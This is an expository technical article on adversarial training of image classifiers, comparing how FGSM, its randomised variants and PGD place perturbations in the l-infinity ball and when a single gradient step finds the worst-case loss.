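# Do single-step adversarial examples cover the l-infinity ball well enough for adversarial training?

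## What are adversarial training and the perturbation ball?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, an algorithm alters each input to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered input. Most of the research concerns images, and most of it allows each pixel value to change by no more than a small amount, ε. The changes within this limit form a cube in several thousand dimensions. The method that needs the least computation creates each training example in a single step from one gradient, and that step lands at or very near a corner of the cube. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether training on such examples is enough to protect the classifier against changes throughout the cube.

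### Adversarial examples and the input gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for a tiny change that would alter the prediction. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise lowered accuracy much less. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% right. The optimised changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and brought accuracy to zero.

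*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·m·n. The increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, which are common values in this subject, the sum increases by about 96m.

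A neural network is nonlinear, but close to a given image it may behave almost linearly, with the input gradient playing the role that the weights play in a linear model. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. The input gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each pixel value, with the network's weights held fixed. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that pixel's value would raise the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradient with respect to the weights in ordinary training.

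### The perturbation ball

The change to an image, δ, is a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel value. Its l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value in the list. The perturbation ball is the set of all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. In mathematics, a ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. This one has flat sides because the l-infinity norm defines the distance.

For an image with two pixel values, the ball would be a square, and with three, a cube. At a corner, every coordinate equals +ε or −ε. Along an edge, one coordinate can vary and all the others equal +ε or −ε. On a face, at least one coordinate equals +ε or −ε. In the interior, every coordinate lies strictly between −ε and +ε.

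Most experiments in this field share one setting, so their results are roughly comparable. They use CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes as 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 coordinates. The usual perturbation limit is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps between the darkest and the brightest value. The usual network is ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer convolutional network small enough to train on a single graphics card. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) uses this setting, as does *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a controlled comparison of more than twenty fast training methods.

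The cube in this setting has 6,144 faces and 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits. In practice, a pixel value already at its maximum cannot rise, so implementations clip the altered image to the valid range, and a few coordinates move by less than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this clipping aside when they reason about corners, as most authors do.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that later work has kept. Let θ be the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The problem is to find

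min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is a search, separately for each image, for the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that worst loss small on average. If the worst loss for an image is low enough, no perturbation in the ball can change its classification. The objective therefore expresses a guarantee over the entire cube, although only one point per image enters the formula.

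Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at this scale. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that it is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always succeeds is very unlikely to exist. Training therefore relies on an attack, an algorithm that returns a perturbation with a high loss. The training loop replaces the image with its perturbed version and updates the weights as usual. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss for smooth functions. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common neural networks are not smooth and attacks find only approximate maxima. The procedure still reduced the adversarial loss steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

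Coverage is a concern because training updates the weights using only the points that the attack returns. Robustness elsewhere in the cube depends on how the network generalises.

### One step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the image and solves that simpler problem:

δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇x L is the input gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. In the linear approximation, each coordinate contributes separately to the loss, so the best perturbation moves every coordinate to its limit in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this gives the true worst case for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at one point.

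Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ(t+1) = clip( δ(t) + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x + δ(t), y)), −ε, +ε ).

The clip operation sets any coordinate below −ε to −ε and any coordinate above +ε to +ε. The start δ(0) is either zero or a random point in the ball, and α is the step size. PGD-k is the attack with k steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 each. Recomputing the gradient at each step takes more computation, but it lets PGD change direction where the loss surface bends.

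Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch of images, for the weights. FGSM training needs a second one for the input, and PGD-k training needs k for the input plus one for the weights, so PGD-7 should take about four times as long as FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, measured about 105 seconds for one pass through CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 and 25 seconds with single-step training, close to that ratio. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a complete run takes about 33 minutes with FGSM and 116 with PGD. On larger datasets and networks, the same ratio can mean a difference of days, which is why researchers are interested in making single-step training work.

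### Robust accuracy and its sudden loss

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, so it depends on the attack used. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against all perturbations in the ball, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist. Many papers now report results under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

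Robust accuracy can fall as training continues. Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before that happens. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, recommend it because robustness can gradually decline even in PGD training. In their CIFAR-10 run, error under PGD rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training.

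Catastrophic overfitting is a different and much more severe failure, in which a network suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks during training while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a fall in accuracy under PGD-10 from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The training loss alone would not have revealed this fall. Wong and colleagues detect catastrophic overfitting by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch.

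### From dismissal to revival

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed both FGSM and training on its output in 2014, and on handwritten digits the training cut a network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. At ε = 8/255, their network classified 74.5% of images correctly under a single-step attack but only 3.0% under a multi-step version of the same attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this could happen. Training can lower its loss either by making the network robust or by distorting the loss surface near each image so that the single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. They also added a small random step before the gradient step (R+FGSM). In the same year, Mądry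 and colleagues found that FGSM training at large ε gave no robustness to PGD. PGD became the standard choice, and most researchers dismissed FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter revived it in 2020 by starting the step from a uniformly random point in the ball and clipping the result back to the ball (RS-FGSM). Under a 50-step PGD attack, their network trained from a zero start had 0% accuracy. With a random start, accuracy was 44% for a step of size ε and 46% for a step of 1.25ε, but it fell back to 0% for a step of 2ε.

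### What "covering the ball" can mean

Wong and colleagues suggested that earlier attempts had failed because the training examples left out the values between −ε and +ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected that explanation later in 2020, but similar ones still appear. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue that with large perturbations of a fixed size, a network can reduce its loss only in the narrow regions they reach, and not across the wider ball. The question is difficult partly because "coverage" can refer to different properties of the training examples, and FGSM does better on some than on others.

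No attack covers the ball by volume, because training samples finitely many points and any finite set of points has zero volume. Coverage is also tiny if we count regions instead. The signs of the coordinates divide the cube into 2^3072 equal boxes, each containing one corner. Pan and Yao train for 100 epochs, so with one perturbation per image per epoch, a run can enter at most 100 of those boxes for any one image. This limit applies to both PGD and FGSM. Since PGD training still produces robust networks, low coverage by volume cannot explain why some training succeeds and some fails.

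Wong and colleagues had in mind a much weaker requirement, that each coordinate take values across its whole range. Plain FGSM doesn't meet it because its coordinates are almost all −ε or +ε, whereas a random start adds intermediate values. But even when every coordinate covers its whole range, the points can miss nearly all of the cube.

The min-max objective requires neither of these, only the points in the ball where the loss is high. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits, and the linear classifier shows why. If all its weights have the same size and each coordinate moves by ε in a random direction, the sum typically shifts by 1.7 times the weight, compared with 96 times when the signs match. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random noise helps. A network trained with random noise of ±ε on each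 pixel, which amounts to random corners, had 86.2% error under FGSM. One trained with noise spread evenly over the whole interval had 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% of a network with no such training, even though the noise gave every coordinate its full range of values. FGSM training uses only two values per coordinate and reduced the error to 17.9%, but this figure overstates the network's robustness because the test used the attack it had trained on. The two noise results do not have this problem, and they show that a full range of values is not sufficient for robustness.

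How well FGSM covers the ball, in the sense of finding its high-loss points, can change during training as the network changes. While the loss is close to linear within the ball, the corner FGSM selects has close to the highest loss possible there. Once the loss becomes sharply curved, FGSM can select a harmless corner even though there are damaging perturbations elsewhere in the ball.

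## Which points of the ball does each attack produce?

An attack turns an image into one point of the perturbation ball, and simple arithmetic gives the values each coordinate of that point can take. The attacks covered here all follow the sign of a gradient, so we count a coordinate's change as positive when it has the same sign as the gradient and negative when it has the opposite sign. Under the linear approximation, a positive change raises the loss.

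### FGSM and R+FGSM

FGSM moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its gradient and so ends at a corner of the ball. It involves no randomness, so the same network and image always give the same corner.

A coordinate can move by less than ε for two reasons. If its gradient is exactly zero, the sign function returns zero and the coordinate does not move. Clipping to the valid pixel range can also shorten the step. With ε = 8/255, for example, a pixel value of 250 can rise by only 5 instead of 8, because the maximum is 255.

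In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and reported the l2 norm (straight-line length) of the perturbations. At ε = 8/255, a corner of the ball is ε√3072 = 1.739 from the center, but the perturbations measured 1.666. A perturbation would have this length if about 250 of its 3,072 coordinates had not moved and the rest had moved by the full ε. The shortfall was 4% to 5% at every step size from 1/255 to 8/255. Pixels near the end of their range would lose more of a large step than of a small one, so the most likely cause is pixels that were already fully dark or fully bright and could not move outwards. Ignoring this effect simplifies the arithmetic for the other attacks.

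R+FGSM first moves each coordinate by ε/2 in a random direction. It then computes the gradient at that point and takes a sign step of ε/2. If the two moves have the same sign, the coordinate ends at ±ε; otherwise they cancel and it ends at exactly 0. On CIFAR-10, about 1,536 of the 3,072 coordinates end at 0 and the rest at ±ε.

In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) write R+FGSM as a random move of ε − α followed by a step of adjustable size α. Coordinates end at ε where the two moves have the same sign and at 2α − ε where they have opposite signs, so changing α changes the second value but does not add a third. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's variant starts at a random corner, takes a step of 1.5ε and clips, so every coordinate ends at either 0.5ε or ε.

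R+FGSM perturbations are shorter than those of FGSM, yet Tramèr and colleagues found that R+FGSM clearly outperformed FGSM at the same ε, on networks with and without adversarial training. They explain this by the sharp curvature of the loss very close to the image, which can make the gradient there misleading. R+FGSM measures the gradient a short distance away, and the benefit of doing so outweighed the lost length.

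### RS-FGSM

RS-FGSM starts each coordinate at a value u, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. The gradient step moves it to u + α, and clipping brings anything above +ε back to +ε. The coordinate ends at the limit whenever u is at least ε − α. That part of the starting interval has width α, and the whole interval has width 2ε, so

P(coordinate ends at the limit) = α / (2ε), for α ≤ 2ε.

A coordinate has a 50% probability of reaching the limit when the step size α is ε, 62.5% when it is 1.25ε, and 100% when it is 2ε. Wong and colleagues got their best result with a step of 1.25ε. A coordinate that does not reach the limit is equally likely to end anywhere between α − ε and ε.

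This derivation assumes that a coordinate's own starting value does not affect the sign of its gradient. The assumption holds exactly when the gradient is constant within the ball. De Jorge and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate the length of perturbations.

On CIFAR-10 with a step of 1.25ε, an average of 1,920 of the 3,072 coordinates end at ±ε, with a standard deviation of about 27 across draws. The other 1,152 end between 0.25ε and ε from their original values, in the direction of the gradient's sign. At ε = 8/255, that is a change of 2 to 8 brightness levels.

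A point is in the interior of the ball only if no coordinate reaches its limit, which has probability 0.375^3072, or about 10^−1309. The probability of an exact corner is about 10^−627. In practice, then, RS-FGSM always gives a point on a face of the ball, with well over half of its coordinates at their limits.

Wong and colleagues write that a step of ε from a random start may not reach the boundary of the ball, and that a step of 2ε forces the perturbation onto it. A single coordinate may stop short of its limit after a step of ε, but with 3,072 coordinates, at least one practically always reaches its limit, which is enough to put the point on the boundary. A step of 2ε pushes every coordinate to its limit, so the point lands on a corner. The random start then affects only where the attack measures the gradient, because clipping removes its other effects.

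The intermediate values that RS-FGSM adds also leave a gap. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, no coordinate ends between −0.25ε and +0.25ε, the middle quarter of its range, because even a coordinate that starts at −ε and moves up reaches +0.25ε, and the same holds in the other direction. With a step of ε there is no gap overall, but a coordinate with a given gradient sign still uses only half of its range.

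### Attacks that leave the ball

N-FGSM adds noise to the image, computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes a full step of ε without clipping the result back to the ball. The default noise is uniform between −2ε and +2ε, so a coordinate that the step increases can end anywhere from −ε to 3ε from its original value. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value can change by up to 24 brightness levels.

With N-FGSM, half of the coordinates end beyond +ε, and a quarter end on the negative side. The perturbation stays within the ball only if all 3,072 coordinates stay within their limits, which has a probability of 2^−3072. N-FGSM therefore trains almost entirely on points outside the set of changes the network should resist.

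De Jorge and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as data augmentation (random variation added to the training images) rather than as part of the attack. The attack is then ordinary FGSM applied to the noisy image, and it ends at a corner of a cube around that image. They also argue that clipping around the original image makes the noise interfere with the gradient step. If the noise moves a coordinate close to +ε, clipping cuts off most of a positive step. In RS-FGSM with a nominal step of 1.25ε, the gradient moves a coordinate by only 0.86ε on average.

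Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had tried RS-FGSM without clipping a year earlier. Their noise stays between −ε and +ε, so after a step of ε, each coordinate of the perturbation is between 0 and 2ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Half of the coordinates exceed ε, as in N-FGSM, but none moves against the gradient.

### The path of PGD

In the PGD-7 attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each step is a quarter of ε. If the attack starts at zero and a coordinate's gradient keeps the same sign, that coordinate's perturbation reaches +ε or −ε at the fourth step and stays there for the last three.

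The argument for RS-FGSM also applies to several steps from a random start, with the total length of the steps in place of α. Seven steps bring a coordinate to its limit with probability 87.5% and otherwise leave it between 0.75ε and ε. Ten steps can cross the whole ball, so every coordinate reaches +ε. If the gradient is constant within the ball, PGD-10 ends at the same corner that FGSM finds in one step.

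A coordinate can end between −ε and +ε if the sign of its gradient changes during the attack. If the loss is highest at some value inside this range, the coordinate steps back and forth across that value and ends within about one step of it. If a coordinate is at +ε and the sign of its gradient changes just before the last step, it ends at 0.75ε.

An intermediate value in the output of PGD-10 with these steps therefore shows that the gradient changed sign during the attack, which is evidence that the loss is nonlinear. In RS-FGSM, an intermediate value reflects only the coordinate's random starting point. The loss is not especially high there, and under the linear approximation it would be higher at the limit.

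The table gives values calculated for a loss whose gradient is constant within the ball. Positive values are in the gradient's direction. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between two perturbations of the same image, each from a separate random start. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Attack | Values of a coordinate | Share exactly at the limit | Cosine between two runs |
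|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 100% | 1 |
| R+FGSM | 0 or ε | 50% | 0.50 |
| RS-FGSM, step ε | 0 to ε | 50% | 0.84 |
| RS-FGSM, step 1.25ε | 0.25ε to ε | 62.5% | 0.94 |
| RS-FGSM, step 2ε | ε | 100% | 1 |
| N-FGSM | −ε to 3ε | 0% (half lie beyond it) | 0.43 |
| PGD-7, step ε/4, random start | 0.75ε to ε | 87.5% | 0.998 |
| PGD-10, step ε/4, random start | ε | 100% | 1 |

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define the diversity of an attack as one minus this cosine. By that measure, RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε scores 0.06, only slightly above plain FGSM's 0. R+FGSM scores 0.50, even though its coordinates take only two values, 0 and ε. An attack can therefore produce varied directions without a wide range of values, or the reverse.

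In real training the gradient is not constant and the weights change between epochs, so even FGSM produces different corners for the same image. To measure this variety on CIFAR-10, De Jorge and colleagues collected the perturbations of each test image over several epochs and counted the independent directions needed to explain 90% of the variance. Early in training, while all the networks were still robust, N-FGSM perturbations spread over the most directions, followed by those of PGD-10. The random start in RS-FGSM added only a little variety compared with plain FGSM.

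### Why no attack covers the volume

The coordinates' signs divide the ball into 2^3072 boxes, each half as wide as the ball, and using larger boxes would not reduce the number needed. Suppose training on one point made the network robust throughout a cube around it, which is a generous assumption. Any two corners of the ball are 2ε apart in at least one coordinate, so a cube narrower than the ball can contain only one corner. Every corner would therefore need its own training point, even if the cubes were 99% as wide as the ball.

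Even leaving aside the corners, which take up no volume, training does not cover most of the ball. A run of 100 epochs supplies 100 points per image, which would be too few even if each point covered a cube 99% as wide as the ball. Such a cube has only about 4 × 10^−14 of the ball's volume, because the factor of 0.99 applies 3,072 times, so it would take at least 25 trillion of them to fill the ball.

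Adding randomness to the attack does little to increase how much of the ball it covers. With a step of 1.25ε, RS-FGSM never produces a point in the middle quarter of any coordinate's range. For an input with 3072 coordinates, all the points it can produce therefore lie in a region with 0.75^3072 of the ball's volume, or about 10^−384.

### Where strong attacks end up

Because training can use so few points, it matters whether the harmful ones are in a recognisable place. For successfully adversarially trained networks, several kinds of evidence indicate that the harmful points are at or near the ball's corners.

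In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and the perturbations ended mostly at corners of the ball. Wong and colleagues likewise found that PGD perturbations of a robust network lie near the boundary, whereas those of a network that has catastrophically overfitted tend to lie further inside.

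PGD can end at corners for reasons unrelated to the network, which weakens this evidence. If the step size is at least 2ε, every step moves every coordinate to one of its limits, so the attack always ends at a corner. Smaller steps create a milder bias toward corners, because clipping holds a coordinate at its limit for as long as its gradient sign stays the same. Moon and colleagues also saw similar results on ImageNet, using a network without adversarial training.

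A better test is to search only the corners and see how much weaker the attack becomes. Moon and colleagues did this with a black-box attack, which can query the network's loss but not its gradients. Trying every corner would take 2^3072 queries on CIFAR-10, so they used a greedy search. It divides the image into 192 blocks, each covering 4 × 4 pixels in one colour channel, and sets the perturbation in each block to +ε or −ε. It flips a block's sign when this raises the loss. After going through all the blocks, it splits each into four and continues.

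With at most 20,000 queries per image, the search found a misclassified corner for 48.0% of 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly. PGD with 20 steps and full access to the gradients succeeded on 47.2%. The difference is eight images, so the two attacks are effectively tied. Two other black-box attacks, which estimate the gradient and are not restricted to corners, succeeded on 29.5% and 38.6%.

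Half of the search's successful attacks took at most 356 queries, and most attacks finished while the blocks were still coarse. Many of the harmful corners therefore have the same sign across whole patches of the image.

A success rate shows only that a harmful corner exists, but the inner maximisation is meant to find the highest loss. Moon and colleagues also compared losses on 100 images. A greedy search that only added positive signs found corners with about the same loss as PGD's solution, and a search that could also reverse its earlier choices found corners with slightly higher loss. These results do not prove that the worst perturbation is always a corner. A single run of PGD can miss high-loss points in the interior, and some images might have harmful perturbations only there. But for this network, restricting the search to corners did not noticeably reduce the loss it reached compared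 with PGD.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, approached the question with an attack that has no clipping to push it towards corners. Frank-Wolfe is a general method for optimising within a convex set, such as a cube. At each step, the attack computes the corner that FGSM would choose from the current point, and then moves part of the way towards that corner:

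δ(t+1) = (1 − γ)·δ(t) + γ·ε·sign(∇x L(θ, x + δ(t), y)).

The fraction γ is 1 at the first step and shrinks after that, so the final perturbation is a weighted average of corners of the ball. A coordinate ends at ±ε only if its gradient had the same sign at every step; otherwise it ends somewhere between −ε and ε.

This makes the l2 length of the perturbation informative. A corner has the greatest possible length, ε√d for d coordinates. A random point of the ball is only about 0.58 times as long. For an attack with two steps, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts show that

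length / (ε√d) = √(1 − 4·(s/d)·γ(1 − γ)),

where s is the number of coordinates whose sign changes and γ is the fraction used in the second step. If the second step goes halfway, the coordinates with a changed sign end at 0 and the rest stay at ±ε. The ratio is then 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.84 when 30% do. With more steps, the formula adds up the disagreements between every pair of steps, and the ratio still reaches 1 only if no sign ever changes.

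Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20 steps of this attack with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures. The perturbations had nearly the maximum length on networks trained with PGD-10. They were shorter on ordinarily trained networks, although at least one coordinate still moved by close to ε. The attack was the same, so the difference must come from the networks. This is stronger evidence than the PGD results that harmful points appear near corners because the networks are robust, and not just because of how the attack moves.

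A strong attack can end near a different corner from the one FGSM reaches. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also compared the gradient signs at the original image with those at the FGSM corner. On robust networks, as few as 10% of the signs differed, or about 300 of the 3,072 coordinates. At each of these coordinates, the gradient at the corner points back towards the image, so a small move inwards would raise the loss. The FGSM corner is therefore usually not quite the point of highest loss, even on a robust network.

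## When is a single corner enough?

The gap between the loss at FGSM's corner and the highest loss in the ball depends on how the loss curves between the image and the ball's edge. Below, L(δ) is the loss after a perturbation δ, with the image and the weights held fixed, and g is the input gradient at δ = 0.

### Linear losses

If the loss is linear within the ball, then L(δ) = L(0) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. Each term is at most ε times the absolute value of its gradient entry, so the loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. FGSM's corner reaches this limit. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, gives this proof and adds that a coordinate with zero gradient can take any value without changing the result.

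FGSM can also be exact when the loss is curved. Suppose each coordinate's gradient keeps the same sign throughout the ball. Moving the coordinates one at a time to FGSM's values then never lowers the loss, so FGSM's corner is a maximum. Logistic regression works this way. With labels y = ±1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is curved but always rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The worst loss in the ball is exactly

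log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

and FGSM finds it for every image. The gradient's sign pattern is −y·sign(w), so at any moment in training the whole dataset needs only two corners, one for each class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on the original images and 99% at these corners, with ε a quarter of the full brightness range. For this classifier, training on one corner per image minimises the true worst-case loss, although it samples none of the ball's volume and uses only two values per coordinate.

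### Convex losses

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line between any two of its points. The l-infinity ball is a cube, so every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. If the loss is convex, the loss at that point is at most the same weighted average of the corner losses, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Some corner therefore has a loss at least as high as any point in the ball. Convexity along each coordinate separately is enough, because moving one coordinate at a time to the end of its range with the higher loss never lowers the loss and ends at a corner.

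It need not be FGSM's corner. Consider a linear classifier with three classes and a single pixel value, with ε = 1. The correct class has score 0, class A has score δ − 1 and class B has score −5δ − 4. The usual cross-entropy loss is

L(δ) = log(1 + exp(δ − 1) + exp(−5δ − 4)),

which is convex. At δ = 0, class A is the more likely mistake and the slope is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.69. At δ = −1, class B overtakes the correct class and the loss is 1.35. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that with several classes, a single perturbation usually cannot line up with all of their weight vectors.

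Some evidence suggests that real networks have roughly convex losses near training images. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images along the directions of most extreme curvature. They report that convexity emerges within a few epochs and conclude that the maximum lies on the boundary of the ball. For a cube that conclusion is weak, since a point is on the boundary if even one coordinate is at its limit. From the same convexity assumption, the averaging argument gives the stronger result that some corner attains the maximum.

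Their explanation splits the curvature into a part that is never negative and a part that shrinks as the network's errors shrink. Adversarially trained networks still make many errors under attack, so the second part may still matter. The plots also show only two directions around a few images. Convexity is a reasonable approximation to test, but nobody has shown that it holds across the whole ball.

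### Wrong corner and missed interior

Two small examples show how FGSM can fail. Both have two coordinates, a and b, with ε = 1 and a loss of 0 at the unperturbed image. Adding a constant would make the losses positive without changing anything else.

For the loss a + b/2 − 4ab, the gradient at the origin is (1, 0.5), so FGSM picks the corner (1, 1), where the loss is −2.5. The maximum is 4.5, at (1, −1), so FGSM has picked the **wrong corner**. The term −4ab makes the coordinates interact, so raising either one alone from 0 to 1 increases the loss, but raising both lowers it.

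For the loss a + b − a² − b², the gradient at the origin is (1, 1), so FGSM again picks (1, 1), where the loss is 0, the same as at the origin. The maximum is 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5). No other corner has a higher loss than (1, 1), so even checking every corner would not fix this failure, which is called a **missed interior**.

The two failures need different remedies. In the missed-interior example, a single step half as long lands exactly on the maximum. Changing the step length isn't enough in the wrong-corner example, where the best step along FGSM's direction raises the loss to only 0.14 because the direction is wrong.

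PGD solves both. With steps of 0.25 from the origin, it reaches (0.5, 0.5) in two steps in the missed-interior example and stays there, because the gradient is zero. In the wrong-corner example it goes through

(0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0), (0.5, −0.25), (0.75, −0.5), (1, −0.75)

and reaches (1, −1) at the sixth step. It starts towards FGSM's corner and turns once the gradient of b changes sign. If a training method moved PGD's final point to the nearest corner, it would keep this solution but lose the one at (0.5, 0.5).

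At the corner that FGSM returns, about a tenth of a robust network's gradient signs point back towards the image, which is compatible with either failure. If the loss is convex along one of those coordinates, moving the coordinate to its opposite limit raises the loss more than moving it to any value in between. If the loss curves downwards, the value that maximizes it may lie between the limits.

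### How far FGSM can fall short

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure nonlinearity by the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(δ) − L(0) − g·δ|.

This number limits FGSM's shortfall. Let δ* be the true maximum and δ_F be FGSM's corner. Then

L(δ*) ≤ L(0) + g·δ* + γ ≤ L(0) + g·δ_F + γ ≤ L(δ_F) + 2γ.

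The outer inequalities follow from the definition of γ, applied once at each point. The middle one holds because FGSM maximises the linear part. So FGSM's loss is within 2γ of the true maximum.

In the wrong-corner example, γ is 4, so the bound is 8, and the shortfall is 7. The shortfall is close to the bound because the linear approximation overestimates the loss at FGSM's corner and underestimates it at the best corner. In the missed-interior example, γ is 2, and the shortfall of 0.5 is well below the bound of 4.

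*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* shows that if the loss is smooth, with a gradient that changes by at most β per unit of distance, then γ, the error of the linear approximation, is at most βdε²/2 for d coordinates. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this bound is about 1.5β. Doubling ε doubles the rise that the linear approximation predicts but quadruples the bound on its error, so FGSM becomes less dependable as the ball grows.

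Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The network's gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists. Andriushchenko and Flammarion still found a similar pattern in such networks. They took corner perturbations of 512 test images and set varying shares of the coordinates to zero. The linear error grew with the straight-line length of the remaining perturbation, even though the largest coordinate change stayed at ε. The error was much higher for FGSM's corners than for random ones.

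Qin and colleagues estimated γ during adversarial training of a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. When training used four or more PGD steps, γ was around 0.1, which puts the FGSM loss within about 0.2 of the true maximum. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, which raises the bound to about 20. That bound is useless, since guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, but it doesn't prove that FGSM does badly. The estimates of γ came from a 50-step search, so the true values could be higher. The bound therefore gives almost no guarantee for single-step training, even though it gives a good one for FGSM on networks trained with four or more steps.

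### Gradient alignment

Since finding γ requires a search of its own, Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a cheaper measure. **Gradient alignment** is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point of the ball around it:

E[ cos( ∇x L(x), ∇x L(x + η) ) ], with η uniform in the ball.

The average is over images as well as random points. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles.

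A rough model connects this number to FGSM by treating the entries of the two gradients as correlated normal variables with mean zero. If the cosine is 0.85, the signs differ at about 18% of coordinates, and FGSM's sign pattern gives 85% of the rise that the best pattern for the other gradient would give. At a cosine of 0.95, about 10% of the signs differ. The disagreements are mostly at coordinates with small gradients, where a wrong sign reduces the rise only slightly.

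Alignment ignores changes in the gradient's length. This suits FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs, but it means high alignment does not guarantee a small γ. For example, logistic regression has an alignment of exactly 1, but its loss is curved.

A more serious limitation is that alignment averages over random points, whereas an attack searches for exceptional ones. A loss can be nearly linear at most random points and still curve sharply in the direction of FGSM's corner. The higher linear error at FGSM's corners suggests this may happen.

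Alignment also does not show which failure has occurred. It is about 0.24 in the wrong-corner example and 0.58 in the missed-interior example. But changing the missed-interior loss to a + b − 2.5(a² + b²) lowers its alignment to 0.25, with the maximum still in the interior, now at (0.2, 0.2). Low alignment suggests that FGSM may be failing, but finding out how requires searching the ball.

### Alignment before training begins

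Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that alignment starts high in a simple network. The network has one convolutional layer, which applies m filters to k separate patches of the image, followed by ReLU units and a weighted sum. The filters and output weights are random, the biases are zero, and each patch contains p values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As k and m grow without limit, the alignment is at least

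max{ 1 − √2 · E[ exp(−(w·z)² / (ε²‖w‖²)) ]^(1/2), 0.5 },

where w is a random filter and z a random patch.

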